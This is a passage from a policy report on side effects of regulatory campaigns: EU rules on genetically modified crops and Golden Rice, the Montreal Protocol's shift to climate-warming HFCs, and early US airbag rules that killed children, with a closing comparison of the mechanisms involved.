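Repealing the mandate now might have little effect on the corn market. The EPA calculates that blending 10 percent ethanol into petrol is profitable without it, partly because ethanol raises the octane rating and companies have already built the ethanol plants. A repeal in 2008 would have prevented some of that investment.

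Lobbying in 2026 is mostly about who has to comply. EPA has excused many small refineries, which reduces demand for biofuel unless other companies make up the difference. In October, EPA head Lee Zeldin visited an Iowa ethanol plant with Cooper and proposed restoring the full amount lost to a further round of exemptions for 2025 (Zimmerman, *EPA Proposes Full SRE Volume Reallocation*, 2026). The proposal, which covers 770 million credits, was still not final on 4 December, when fuel retailers were pressing EPA to adopt it (EconoTimes, *Fuel Retailers Urge EPA To Finalize 770 Million-RIN Biofuel Plan*, 2026).

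## European rules on genetically modified crops

Scientists make genetically modified (GM) crops by changing a plant's DNA directly, often by adding a gene from another species. American farmers began planting GM crops on a large scale in 1996, and the first shipments reached Europe late that year, when Europeans were already alarmed about "mad cow" disease in beef. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and farmers' unions campaigned against the crops, and some opponents of AI development now treat those protests as a model. The protesters feared harm to health and wildlife, but many also objected to the power of the companies selling the seed, above all Monsanto. Critics say the campaign led to rules so expensive to satisfy that only companies like Monsanto could afford to comply. If they are right, the campaign undermined one of its goals.

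### What the campaigns won

The first victory was a halt in EU approvals of new GM crops, which lasted from October 1998 to May 2004. No law required the halt, which happened because several governments had said they would block any new crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which found in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay.

Meanwhile the EU rewrote its rules. Directive 2001/18 required an environmental risk assessment before anyone released a GM organism, and monitoring afterwards. Two 2003 regulations required companies to label GM products, including food made from GM crops, and to keep records tracing them from the seed to the shop. Meat, milk and eggs from animals fed GM crops don't need a label, so Europe still imports large amounts of GM animal feed.

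European farmers grow almost no GM crops. The only one approved for cultivation is an insect-resistant maize, grown mainly in Spain. The law is only part of the reason. Even opponents of GM crops attribute the crops' absence to "opposition from consumers and the market", according to GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*.

The last victory came in court. Since the 1930s, plant breeders have used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, hoping that a few will be useful. The directive exempted these plants from its GM rules. By the 2010s scientists could use gene editing, chiefly a tool called CRISPR, to make a specific change to a plant's DNA without leaving any foreign DNA behind. French farmers' and environmental groups argued that gene-edited plants should count as GM organisms. In July 2018 the European Court of Justice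 agreed, and limited the exemption to methods with "a long safety record". Breeders therefore needed full GM approval to sell a plant with a single deliberate mutation, even though they could sell one with thousands of random mutations without an assessment.

### What approval costs

Companies keep their approval costs secret, so economists have had to estimate them from interviews, regulators' records and the files companies submit. *A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs* (Phillips and Williams, 2023) compiles 49 estimates for maize, cotton and soybeans by three research teams led by Carl Pray, Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes and Jose Falck-Zepeda. It also discusses an industry-funded 2011 survey of six large companies by the consultancy Phillips McDougall.

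| Trait and market | Approval cost (millions of US dollars) | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Insect-resistant cotton, India | 2.0 | Pray's team |
| Insect-resistant maize, Philippines | 1.7 | Falck-Zepeda's team |
| Insect-resistant maize, United States | 6.8–14.8 | Kalaitzandonakes's team |
| Insect-resistant maize, EU | 6.9–14.5 | Kalaitzandonakes's team |
| A major trait, two growing countries and five importing markets | 35.1 | Phillips McDougall |

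The 49 estimates average $7.8 million for one trait in one market. This average is less reliable than it looks because 36 of the estimates are the low and high ends of ranges from Kalaitzandonakes's team. Those 36 average about $10.3 million, while the other 13 average $0.9 million. Phillips and Williams themselves doubt that all the estimates are independent.

This kind of cost is the same however much seed the company sells. Suppose a company makes a profit of $10 a year on each hectare planted with its trait. To recover $7.8 million in ten years, it needs farmers to plant 78,000 hectares every year. That is a modest area for maize in a large country, but an unattainable one for most fruit and vegetables. Phillips and Williams estimate that a company would be unlikely to recover even the lowest likely cost, about $500,000, within ten years in at least 40 maize-growing countries. Companies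 mostly don't apply in such places, so few crops are approved there. To the public this looks like a series of rejections, but regulators worldwide have explicitly rejected few if any GM crops on safety grounds.

A delay in approval usually costs more than the required testing. A 2010 study of four GM crops in the Philippines found that quadrupling the direct cost of approval would reduce each crop's net benefit by between 1 and 7 percent. A three-year delay would reduce it by 34 percent for an insect-resistant rice and by 93 percent for a virus-resistant tomato. Large companies can also work around a delay. In the 1990s Monsanto and AgrEvo started selling a GM canola in Canada before Japan had approved it, by keeping the harvest separate from exports to Japan. This saved them two years, worth more than C$100 million. A university with one new plant variety would have struggled to organise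 this.

By these estimates, the approval tests cost about the same in Europe as in the United States, but in Europe a company could pay for all of them and still not get permission to plant.

### Did the rules hand the market to large firms?

European rules did not hand anyone the GM seed market in Europe itself, because there was almost no market to hand over. In 2013 Monsanto withdrew nearly all its applications to grow new GM crops in the EU. The claim that they did makes more sense for the rest of the world, where European rules matter because exporters want to keep their European customers and many poorer countries have copied the rules.

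Graff, Hochman and colleagues (2015) argue that GM crops could have been regulated as lightly as other new seeds, but were regulated more like pesticides because the first GM traits competed with pesticides. The cost of meeting those rules then kept out most other uses of the technology, including traits that ordinary plant breeders had worked on for decades.

Graff and colleagues' most convincing example is insect-resistant cotton in India, which Monsanto and its Indian partner Mahyco got approved in 2002. They searched Indian records and found no patent on the gene in force, so other seed companies could legally have bred it into their own cotton. But each new variety containing the gene needed its own safety approval. Rivals could either spend millions of rupees repeating the tests or pay Monsanto and Mahyco to use their data, and nearly all of them paid. No competing gene won approval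 until 2006, so for four years the approval rules gave Monsanto and Mahyco the kind of control a patent would have given them.

Graff and colleagues go further and suggest that large companies benefit when the public stays wary of GM crops. The economists infer this from the companies' interests, without evidence of what the companies lobbied for.

Small developers became scarcer. The number of independent agricultural biotechnology companies fell from 600 in 1996 to 250 in 2006. By 2014 the United States had cleared about a hundred GM plants for unrestricted growing, and only four came from universities or public institutes: two papayas, a flax and a plum. Calgene, DNA Plant Technology and other small firms had tomatoes cleared in the 1990s but do not appear on the list of cleared plants after 2000.

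But this consolidation happened in the United States, where the European campaigners had the least influence, and much of it happened too early for Directive 2001/18 to have caused it. *The possible deregulation of certain GMOs in the EU* (Ely, van Zwanenberg et al., 2023) cites research showing that pesticide companies had bought all the major American seed companies by the end of the 1990s.

Patents explain the timing better. Under the older system of plant variety protection, a company that bred a new wheat had to let competitors use it to breed their own, and many farmers could save the seed. In the 1980s the United States began to allow patents on engineered genes. The owner of a patented gene could license it across many crops and countries, collect a royalty on every bag of seed and forbid farmers to replant saved seed. Chemical and drug companies had tried to enter the seed business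 in the 1970s, but smaller regional breeders had beaten them. Once they could patent genes, they came back and bought those breeders' seed collections and sales networks.

Economies of scale matter too. In the Phillips McDougall survey, bringing a trait to market cost $136 million, and a company would have needed about $101 million of that even without approval costs. Some of the earlier research included in the $101 million probably also helped meet regulators' requirements, but not most of it.

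Europe's own seed market supports the same conclusion. It is less concentrated than the American one, where four companies had 82 percent of maize seed sales by value in 2016. Estimates of the five largest companies' share of European maize seed range from about half to three-quarters. But five companies control an estimated 95 percent of European vegetable seed. That market has practically no GM products, so something other than GM approvals must have concentrated it.

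Expensive approval was therefore one of several causes of concentration, and probably not the main one. The claim that it affected which crops exist is easier to defend. It gave large companies an incumbent advantage like the one Google gained from consent rules, and made minor crops and non-profit projects hard to finance.

### The opposite forecast

In a study commissioned and paid for by the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, Ely and colleagues predicted that relaxing the rules for gene-edited plants would make the seed market more concentrated. A gene-edited plant can be patented even if the same mutation might have arisen naturally, whereas a conventionally bred plant can't be. If gene-edited plants become easier to sell, breeders will have to work around more patents, which is harder for small breeders because they have fewer lawyers. They also point out that Austria, Germany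 and Switzerland, which grew no GM maize, offered farmers more maize varieties in 2011 than in the 1990s, while the number fell in Spain, which did grow it.

The comparison of countries is weak evidence, since Spain and Austria differ in more than their attitudes to GM maize. The point about patents is stronger, because cheaper approval doesn't remove them. But the prediction relies on the history of older GM crops, which were very expensive to develop. Gene editing is much cheaper in the laboratory, so approval makes up a larger share of the total cost, and removing that expense should help small developers more than it would have in 1996.

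Argentina provides limited but direct evidence about gene editing, and it goes against the Greens' forecast. Since 2015 the country has treated gene-edited organisms as conventional ones if they contain no new combination of genetic material. In 2020 Agustina Whelan, Patricia Gutti and Martín Lema compared the products that developers had submitted under this policy with the GM crops Argentina had approved earlier. Small and medium-sized companies and public research institutes were the main developers of the gene-edited products, whereas multinationals had dominated the GM crops. However, Whelan and Lema worked on the policy as regulators, and the submitted products may have been far from reaching the market. Small companies may also end up selling their plants, or their whole business, to a multinational such as Bayer.

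### Golden Rice

The most serious accusation against the campaign concerns Golden Rice, a crop that was never meant to make money. In 2000 the scientists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced the rice, which produces beta-carotene, a compound the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in countries where poor families eat little besides rice. Golden Rice was supposed to reach farmers within a few years, and Greenpeace opposed it.

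In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million life-years over the previous decade because of the delay to Golden Rice. (Zilberman is also one of Graff's co-authors.) The unit is the disability-adjusted life-year, which adds years lost to early death to years lived with an illness or disability, weighted by its severity. Alexander Stein and colleagues had earlier estimated that India lost 2.3 million such years annually to vitamin A deficiency. They calculated that Golden Rice would save about 0.2 million of these under pessimistic assumptions about how many people ate it and how well it worked, and about 1.4 million under optimistic ones.

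Wesseler and Zilberman's total of 1.4 million life-years comes to roughly 140,000 a year, a cautious estimate of the health benefits. People sometimes misquote the total as 1.4 million deaths. In Stein's figures, 2.3 million life-years correspond to about 70,000 child deaths, and at that ratio 1.4 million life-years would mean about 40,000 deaths.

Their paper mainly aimed to measure the strength of the opposition. In their model, a government approves a crop once the expected benefit exceeds the costs it perceives plus the value of waiting to learn more before a decision it can't easily reverse. Because India had not approved Golden Rice, they could work backwards to estimate how large the perceived costs must have been, and got at least $199 million a year.

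This calculation treats the rice as available from the early 2000s and its absence as a political decision. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover disputed both points in a paper on the Philippines, where breeding had gone furthest. (Glover also co-wrote the Greens/EFA study.) They wrote that the rice was still not ready in 2016 and that its developers had not yet applied for permission to sell it, so no regulator could have been delaying it. Protesters did destroy a trial plot in 2013, but it was one of several.

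The plant's history supports them. The golden rice of 2000 contained too little beta-carotene to be much use, and a version with up to 23 times as much appeared only in 2005. Breeders then had to cross the trait into varieties that Asian farmers would plant. The version they had chosen yielded less than ordinary rice in field trials, so they had to start again with another.

Defenders of Golden Rice can answer that regulation caused some of the breeding trouble. Approval applies to a single "event", meaning one insertion of the new gene at one place in the plant's DNA, and each event needs its own set of tests. A public institute can afford to develop perhaps one, so it has to choose early, and a bad choice sets the work back by years. Breeders of ordinary rice carry many lines forward and discard the poor ones. It is hard to say how many years this added, but it means that breeding delays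 cannot be neatly separated from regulatory ones.

Direct fees were a smaller obstacle. Phillips and Williams list an early estimate of $134,500 for the approval costs of a beta-carotene rice in the Philippines. The final cost was probably higher, since the estimate was made more than a decade before the review finished.

The 1.4 million figure therefore overstates the harm opponents did to India, because for much of that decade there was no rice worth approving. The case against them is stronger for the years after 2017, when the developers applied for approval in the Philippines. The government there approved the rice as food in 2019, and in 2021 it became the first to approve it for cultivation. Farmers then began growing it.

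In April 2024, the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permits. The farmers' network MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others had sued under a constitutional right to a healthy environment, and the court applied the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty about a serious harm counts in favour of preventing it. It ordered the developers to stop growing the rice and an insect-resistant aubergine commercially until government agencies proved that they had met every legal requirement and that both crops were safe. The Supreme Court could still overturn the order. The movement objects to corporate seeds, but public institutions had developed both crops and no corporation was selling them.

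It is unclear how much of this was due to the European campaign. Greenpeace campaigned in both places, and European attitudes influenced Asian governments, but the Philippines had its own laws and had allowed GM maize since 2002. Any lost lives were a side effect for campaigners whose goal was to keep GM crops out of fields. Fewer lives may have been lost than the Indian estimate implies, because vitamin capsules and better diets reduce the same deficiency.

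### The 2026 regulation

On 17 June 2026 the EU partly reversed the 2018 ruling. Regulation 2026/1388 covers plants made with "new genomic techniques", which are gene editing and the insertion of genes from plants that breeders could already cross with the crop. According to the European Commission, the regulation came into force on 16 July 2026, but the old GM rules continue until it starts to apply on 17 July 2028.

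The regulation creates two categories, which Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) compares with England's similar rules on "precision bred" plants.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those that could occur naturally or come from conventional breeding | All other plants made with these techniques |
| Before sale | A check that the plant qualifies | Risk assessment and authorisation under adapted GM rules |
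| Labels | On seed bags only | On seed and food |
| Can a country ban cultivation? | No | Yes |
| Allowed in organic farming? | No | No |

A plant that tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticide can't be in category 1, however small the change. This excludes the two traits that made the first GM crops profitable for pesticide companies, as the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) sets out. The regulation does much less about patents. Developers must declare the relevant patents when they apply for category 1 status, and the Commission will oversee a voluntary code on fair licensing, set up an expert group and study the effects. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026), farmers may still save and replant seed, and nobody may patent traits that occur in nature.

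Friends of the Earth Europe called the vote "a dark day for European citizens" (EUbusiness, *New GMOs*, 2026). It said that the new plants would escape all safety checks, tracing and labelling, and that Bayer, Corteva and BASF would use patents to shut out small breeders. The first complaint is exaggerated, since seed bags need labels, a public database will list the varieties, and the EU can take emergency measures against a dangerous plant. But shoppers will lose the label on category 1 food, and that label was one of the campaign's main victories. Greenpeace Hungary and two other Hungarian groups cite an estimate that 94 percent of the affected plants could fall into that category (Ancsy, *Szakmai szervezetek jogi fellépést sürgetnek az új uniós génkezelési technikákkal szemben*, 2026).

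Scientists also disagree about what counts as equivalent to conventional breeding. The molecular geneticist Michael Antoniou and the campaigner Claire Robinson told the Commission that the regulation's criteria are inadequate on their own (Robinson and Antoniou (2026), in *Submission of Claire Robinson, Co-Director, GMWatch and Michael Antoniou*). Their objection matters most for the detailed rules on evidence, which the Commission must still write before July 2028.

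ARGE Gentechnik-frei (2026), which represents companies in Austria that sell GM-free food, says that without labelling and tracing, these companies face large obstacles in keeping the new plants out of their supplies. The regulation helps organic farmers a little by excusing traces they could not technically avoid, but someone still has to pay to keep the crops apart.

Slovakia has asked the Court of Justice to annul the regulation, and a group led by the German organic breeder Dottenfelder Bio-Saat has brought its own case in the EU's General Court. Both cases appeared on the EU's court website on 23 September, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, cited health fears and said it was again "only about business" (Týden.cz's *Fico* (2026)).

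### Who foresaw the effect on small developers

Opponents of GM crops correctly predicted that the seed industry would become more concentrated. European politicians were already discussing how the technology would affect the structure of farming when they debated the first rules in the 1980s. But the campaigners blamed patents and corporate strategy for this concentration, and asked for stricter approval rules as part of the remedy.

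It was mostly economists, plant scientists and the industry who warned that the approval process itself favours large companies. In 2004 Graff and Zilberman asked whether European policy served the interests of chemical companies. The same year, an industry executive quoted by Ely and colleagues wrote that a new trait needed peak sales of $175 million to $200 million a year to justify its costs, and that few ideas could reach that level. In 2005 the plant scientist Kent Bradford and colleagues argued that regulators should judge a plant by its traits, not by the method that produced it.

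These warnings came too late to influence Directive 2001/18 or the labelling rules of 2003. But they were more than a decade old when the French groups went to court over gene editing, and by then economists had published the cost estimates. The groups may have known about both the warnings and the estimates and still thought the tests were worth having.

They could also have asked for strict tests that small developers could afford. China and India subsidise approval for government institutes and some local companies without weakening the tests. A rule requiring the first applicant to share its safety data for a fixed fee would have prevented most of what happened with Indian cotton.

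## Ozone protection and airbags: side effects that were corrected

The campaigns to protect the ozone layer and to put airbags in American cars both won rules that had serious side effects. The ozone treaty led manufacturers to switch to gases that warm the climate, and early airbags killed children. Both policies have still done far more good than harm, partly because governments later changed the rules.

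### From one gas to another

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, release chlorine there, which destroys ozone. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this in 1974. American environmental groups campaigned against CFC aerosols, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which initially required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

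Refrigerators still needed a coolant. Manufacturers turned first to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do very little, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022). But many HFCs are strong greenhouse gases. By the Montreal Protocol's figures, a kilogram of HFC-134a, long the standard coolant in car air conditioners, causes as much warming over a century as 1,430 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

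By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, doubling every five to seven years. *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, attributes the growth mainly to the replacement of CFCs and HCFCs, along with rising demand for cooling. According to the briefing, annual HFC emissions would have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050 without new limits, from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to 4.26 billion.

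The treaty helped the climate even with the growth in HFCs. It lists a global warming potential of 10,900 for CFC-12, which HFC-134a replaced in cars, so each kilogram replaced cut the warming effect by 87 percent. WMO estimates that reducing ozone-depleting gases will avoid 0.5 to 1°C of warming by mid-century, though it compares this with an extreme scenario in which their use grows by 3 to 3.5 percent every year. HFC growth was a loss only compared with a treaty that steered companies towards better substitutes from the start.

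Such substitutes existed for some products. In the early 1990s Greenpeace worked with an East German manufacturer on "Greenfreeze", a refrigerator cooled by propane and butane. These gases cause very little warming, but they are flammable, which makes them harder to use in large air-conditioning systems.

### How the treaty allowed for correction

The negotiators in 1987 did not know how fast CFC use would have to fall, so they included in the treaty a procedure for revising the limits. Article 6 requires members to assess the controls at least every four years from 1990, using panels of experts. Three panels now cover the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics. About 230 scientists from 30 countries worked on the 2022 scientific assessment, and its reviewers sent more than 3,500 comments. Members receive the assessments before their annual meetings, where they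 can act on them.

Members can change the treaty's controls in two ways. An *adjustment* speeds up the schedule for a gas the treaty already controls. Members have to seek consensus first, but can decide by a two-thirds vote if that fails. The result binds every member without national ratification. An *amendment* can add new gases, but it binds only the countries that ratify it.

Members used the faster method within three years. In June 1990 they tightened the original limits on the basis of the first assessments, and the change took effect in March 1991 (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). They made five more rounds of adjustments by 2007. At the 1990 meeting they agreed to create what became the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay for poorer ones to replace equipment and train technicians.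 Without the fund, countries such as China and India had little reason to join, since rich countries had caused most of the damage.

HFCs needed an amendment because they were not on the Montreal Protocol's list of controlled substances. They barely affect ozone, so it wasn't obvious that they belonged in an ozone treaty. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, already covered them, but it limited each rich country's total greenhouse gas emissions and did not require cuts to HFCs in particular. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius, two island states threatened by rising seas, proposed adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, which could limit their manufacture and sale directly. Countries agreed to the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, after seven years of negotiations.

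| Countries | First limit on HFCs | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
| Most richer countries | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries | Freeze in 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| Ten very hot countries in the Middle East and South Asia | Freeze in 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

The delegates also considered how this rule might go wrong. An air conditioner's electricity use often causes more emissions than its coolant leaks, so switching to a less efficient coolant could increase total emissions. The Ozone Secretariat says members therefore asked the technology panel to review energy efficiency and the Multilateral Fund to work out the cost of maintaining or improving it. The members did not set a binding efficiency standard.

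### Ozone recovery and warming avoided

By November 2026, countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. WMO expects ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

The last two Antarctic ozone holes show why a single year is a poor measure of a policy. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in decades, with a peak ozone loss more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. The hole averaged 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season. A NASA ozone specialist estimated that it could have been 1 to 2 million square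 miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and 175 of the treaty's 198 members have ratified the Kigali Amendment. WMO estimates that compliance will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), from an environmental advocacy institute, gives a larger figure for the whole treaty, 2.5°C of avoided warming by 2100. Of this, 0.85°C comes from protecting forests and other plants from ultraviolet damage, so that they keep absorbing carbon. The 2.5°C figure is less certain than the mid-century one because, over such a long period, governments would probably have limited CFCs even without the treaty.

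Monitoring has also revealed cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, although countries were supposed to have stopped making it by 2010. Researchers used measurements to trace at least half of the unexpected emissions to eastern China, and emissions then fell substantially.

Other emissions continue. The treaty exempts gases that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that emissions from this use, along with space debris, could delay ozone recovery by up to a decade. Emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making an HCFC, are up to eight times higher than expected. At their November 2026 meeting, the treaty's members asked for more analysis of HFC-23 and approved $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, but they could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations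 in regions that have few.

### How advocates won the airbag

In the 1960s Ralph Nader and other American safety advocates persuaded Congress to regulate car design. They wanted crash protection that worked automatically, because few people wore seat belts. Even in 1984, only about 14 percent of American drivers wore them.

Federal regulators first proposed automatic protection in 1969, and most carmakers fought it for the next two decades. The Carter administration ordered it in 1977, when Joan Claybrook, a former colleague of Nader's, headed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The Reagan administration cancelled the order in 1981. Insurance companies, which wanted fewer injury claims, sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not properly justified the cancellation. A new rule in 1984 phased in automatic protection from the 1987 model year,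 but let carmakers choose between airbags and belts that fastened themselves. In 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars and light trucks by the end of the decade.

### Why early airbags killed people

NHTSA tested automatic protection by crashing a car into a wall at up to 30 miles per hour, using unbelted dummies the size of an average man. Most Americans did not wear seat belts when the agency designed the test.

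A car that hits a wall at that speed stops in about a tenth of a second, while an unbelted driver keeps moving forward. If the car slows at a steady rate, the driver crosses a 30-centimetre gap to the steering wheel in about 0.07 seconds. The car has to detect the crash and fill the bag within that time, so early airbags burst out at up to 200 miles per hour. A gentler bag would be enough for a belted driver, because the belt holds the driver back.

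A fully inflated airbag cushions a person who hits it, but one that is still inflating can break the neck of someone right in front of it. A rear-facing infant seat in the front of the car puts the baby's head close to the passenger airbag in the dashboard. Hard braking before a crash throws an unbelted child forward toward the same airbag, and short drivers sit close to the wheel. Many of the people killed this way were in minor crashes they would probably have survived without an airbag.

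Engineers had known about this danger for two decades. American researchers published work on airbags and badly positioned children in 1972, and Swedish researchers tested the effect on pigs in 1974. General Motors raised the risk with regulators in the 1970s, and in the middle of that decade it sold about 10,000 cars whose passenger airbags inflated less forcefully in milder crashes. The 1984 rule required neither this partial remedy nor any test with a child-sized dummy.

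The warning came partly from companies that opposed the mandate, which made it easy to dismiss as an excuse. Regulators considered the problem and expected manufacturers to solve it through design. But many manufacturers satisfied the rule with one powerful bag.

### What regulators changed

An airbag first killed a child in 1993. NHTSA began to count such deaths through a team that investigated unusual crashes in detail. The number rose quickly as more cars with passenger airbags came onto the roads.

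The agency first tried warnings. It required more prominent labels and told parents to put children under 13 in the back seat and never to put a rear-facing infant seat in front of an active airbag. It advised drivers to sit at least 10 inches from the centre of the wheel. In March 1997 it let carmakers replace the test that crashed unbelted dummies into a wall with a sled test that simulated a gentler crash. This allowed them to reduce the force of airbags by roughly 20 to 35 percent, and most did so in their 1998 models. From January 1998, people at particular risk could also get permission to have a switch fitted to turn the airbag off.

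Congress then told NHTSA to require better airbags, and the agency issued the rule in May 2000. Carmakers had to run tests with dummies representing a one-year-old, a three-year-old, a six-year-old and a small woman. They could pass the child tests by making the bag inflate gently or by fitting sensors that switched it off when a child was in the seat. The rule applied to a growing share of new cars from September 2003, and to nearly all three years later.

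Public Citizen, the consumer group that Nader founded and Claybrook by then led, objected to part of the rule. NHTSA had brought back the wall crash test for unbelted dummies, but at a maximum of 25 miles per hour, and the group wanted the original 30. It argued that bad designs had killed the children and that carmakers could pass the harder test with safer bags. Some early airbags had indeed passed at 30 miles per hour without being especially dangerous to children, but dangerous ones had passed too. Public Citizen lost its court challenge in 2004.

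NHTSA attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags inflating in low-speed crashes. Most of the dead were children and infants, and nearly nine in ten were in vehicles built before the 1998 models. The gentler airbags in later models do not account for the whole difference, because older cars were on the road for more of that period and parents were also moving children to the back seat.

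The agency estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives from 1987 to 2017, based on how much less often people die in comparable crashes when they have an airbag. Its estimate for 2017 is about 2,800, far below the 9,000 a year that the government predicted in 1977. This is partly because most people now wear belts. Even so, airbags have saved well over a hundred people for each one they are known to have killed.

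That ratio doesn't show the harm to children. In 1997 Elisa Braver and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated that passenger airbags reduced deaths among front-seat passengers in frontal crashes by 18 percent overall, but increased them by 34 percent among children under ten. The mandate was a success with a terrible side effect if the goal was to reduce total road deaths, but it backfired for anyone trying to protect children in the front seat until the airbags changed.

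### Why correction was possible

People could measure the harm in both cases. Investigators could examine a wrecked car and establish that the airbag had killed a child, and chemists could measure HFCs in the air and calculate the warming they would cause. Nobody can measure the harm done when consent rules stop a specialist website from ever opening.

In both cases, someone was also responsible for looking for side effects. The Montreal Protocol requires regular assessments whether or not its members suspect a problem. NHTSA had no fixed timetable for assessing airbags, but it investigated crashes as part of its ordinary work. The airbag deaths would have come to light without those investigations, because parents knew what had killed their children, but the growth of HFCs would have been much easier to miss without regular assessments.

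The rules were also easier to change than most laws. NHTSA could rewrite its crash test without a vote in Congress, and it issued the 1997 change within three months of proposing it. Members of the ozone treaty could tighten existing limits at an annual meeting. Political pressure was still necessary. After an airbag killed his seven-year-old daughter in 1995, Robert Sanders organised other parents to demand safer designs, and the 2000 rule followed an act of Congress. The Kigali Amendment took seven years of talks even though the treaty already had the experts, the meetings and the fund.

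The companies involved had little reason to defend the flaws. Carmakers had never wanted the 30-mile-per-hour unbelted test and were glad to see it relaxed. Large chemical companies had developed replacements for HFCs, some of them patented, and many of these companies supported the phase-down. American corn growers, by contrast, would lose money if Congress repealed the ethanol mandate.

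## What the cases share and who gave warning

Only one of the seven victories, the European biofuel target in its effect on palm biodiesel, very probably left its main goal worse off. Many campaigners had turned against the target before it passed. In the other cases, most of the harm fell on people or goals that were not the campaign's main concern.

| Victory | Main mechanisms | Type of outcome | When the harm became visible | Earliest documented warning | Corrected? |
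|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU consent rules (2009, 2016) | Formal compliance, incumbent advantage, lock-in | Some success on tracking, plain failure on choice, side effects on users and small firms | Within weeks of the GDPR taking effect | 2011, economists | Not yet |
| FOSTA-SESTA (2018) | Displacement | Side effect on sex workers, effect on trafficking unknown | Within days | Before the 2018 votes, sex workers and some anti-trafficking groups | No, though a court narrowed it |
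| German nuclear exit (2000, 2011) | Substitution | Side effect on health, or backfire for supporters who wanted cleaner air | After 8 years, when economists estimated the deaths | 2012, economists, about fuel and carbon but not deaths | No |
| Biofuel mandates (US 2007, EU 2009) | A measure that omits the harm, substitution, lock-in | US disputed, EU palm biodiesel very probably a backfire | Modelled within 2 months of the US law, measured on US farmland after 14 years | 2005, an energy researcher | EU partly, US no |
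| EU rules on GM crops (2001–2018) | Incumbent advantage | Side effect on small developers and minor crops | After about 10 years, through cost estimates | 2004, economists and an industry executive | Partly, from 2028 |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Substitution | Success, with a side effect on the climate | Within 10 years | By 1997, climate negotiators | Yes, in 2016 |
| US airbag rule (1984) | A measure that omits the harm | Success overall, backfire for children in front seats | After 9 years | 1972, safety researchers | Yes, in 1997 and 2000 |

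Earlier warnings may well exist for several of these.

### Six mechanisms and when to expect them

*Substitution* is likely when people still need what the restricted product supplied and the next cheapest option is worse, as coal was in Germany. The substitute is harder to predict when nobody sells it yet. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) reports that the American analysts who first assessed CFC limits did not expect HFC-134a to replace CFC-12 in refrigeration. In 1986 nobody could produce HFC-134a commercially, but by the early 1990s most new American car air conditioners contained it. HFC-134a made the treaty cheaper than forecast, but it also created the treaty's main side effect.

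*Displacement* is likely when an activity can move cheaply, its customers can follow, and the rule applies only within one country or to one type of supplier. Websites, for example, can change countries in a day. Palm oil production didn't have to move, because fuel and food companies could swap plantations.

*Formal compliance* is likely when firms choose how to comply, real compliance would cost them money, and inspectors seldom come. An American rule on lead shows why it matters what inspectors check. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level of lead in workplace air from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre. It expected smelters to install better ventilation and new equipment, but most relied mainly on respirators and hygiene. In 1994 most plants still exceeded even the old limit, according to *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts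 in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory agency of Congress. Yet fewer workers had dangerous levels of lead in their blood. The smelters had served part of the rule's purpose without meeting its air limit, whereas many cookie banners meet the letter of the law without serving its purpose.

*Incumbent advantage* arises when complying with a rule costs a small firm about as much as a large one, as with consent requests or safety tests. A large company's support for a rule is a hint that it expects to gain. Harrington and colleagues suggest that DuPont may have seen the end of CFCs as a chance to win market share, because it held patents on promising substitutes. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written for a particular technology generally entrench incumbents, and prefers to leave most problems to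 general rules on harm, contract and fraud. The seven cases support a weaker claim, because Google's measured gain from the consent rules was small and patents probably did more than approval costs to concentrate the seed industry.

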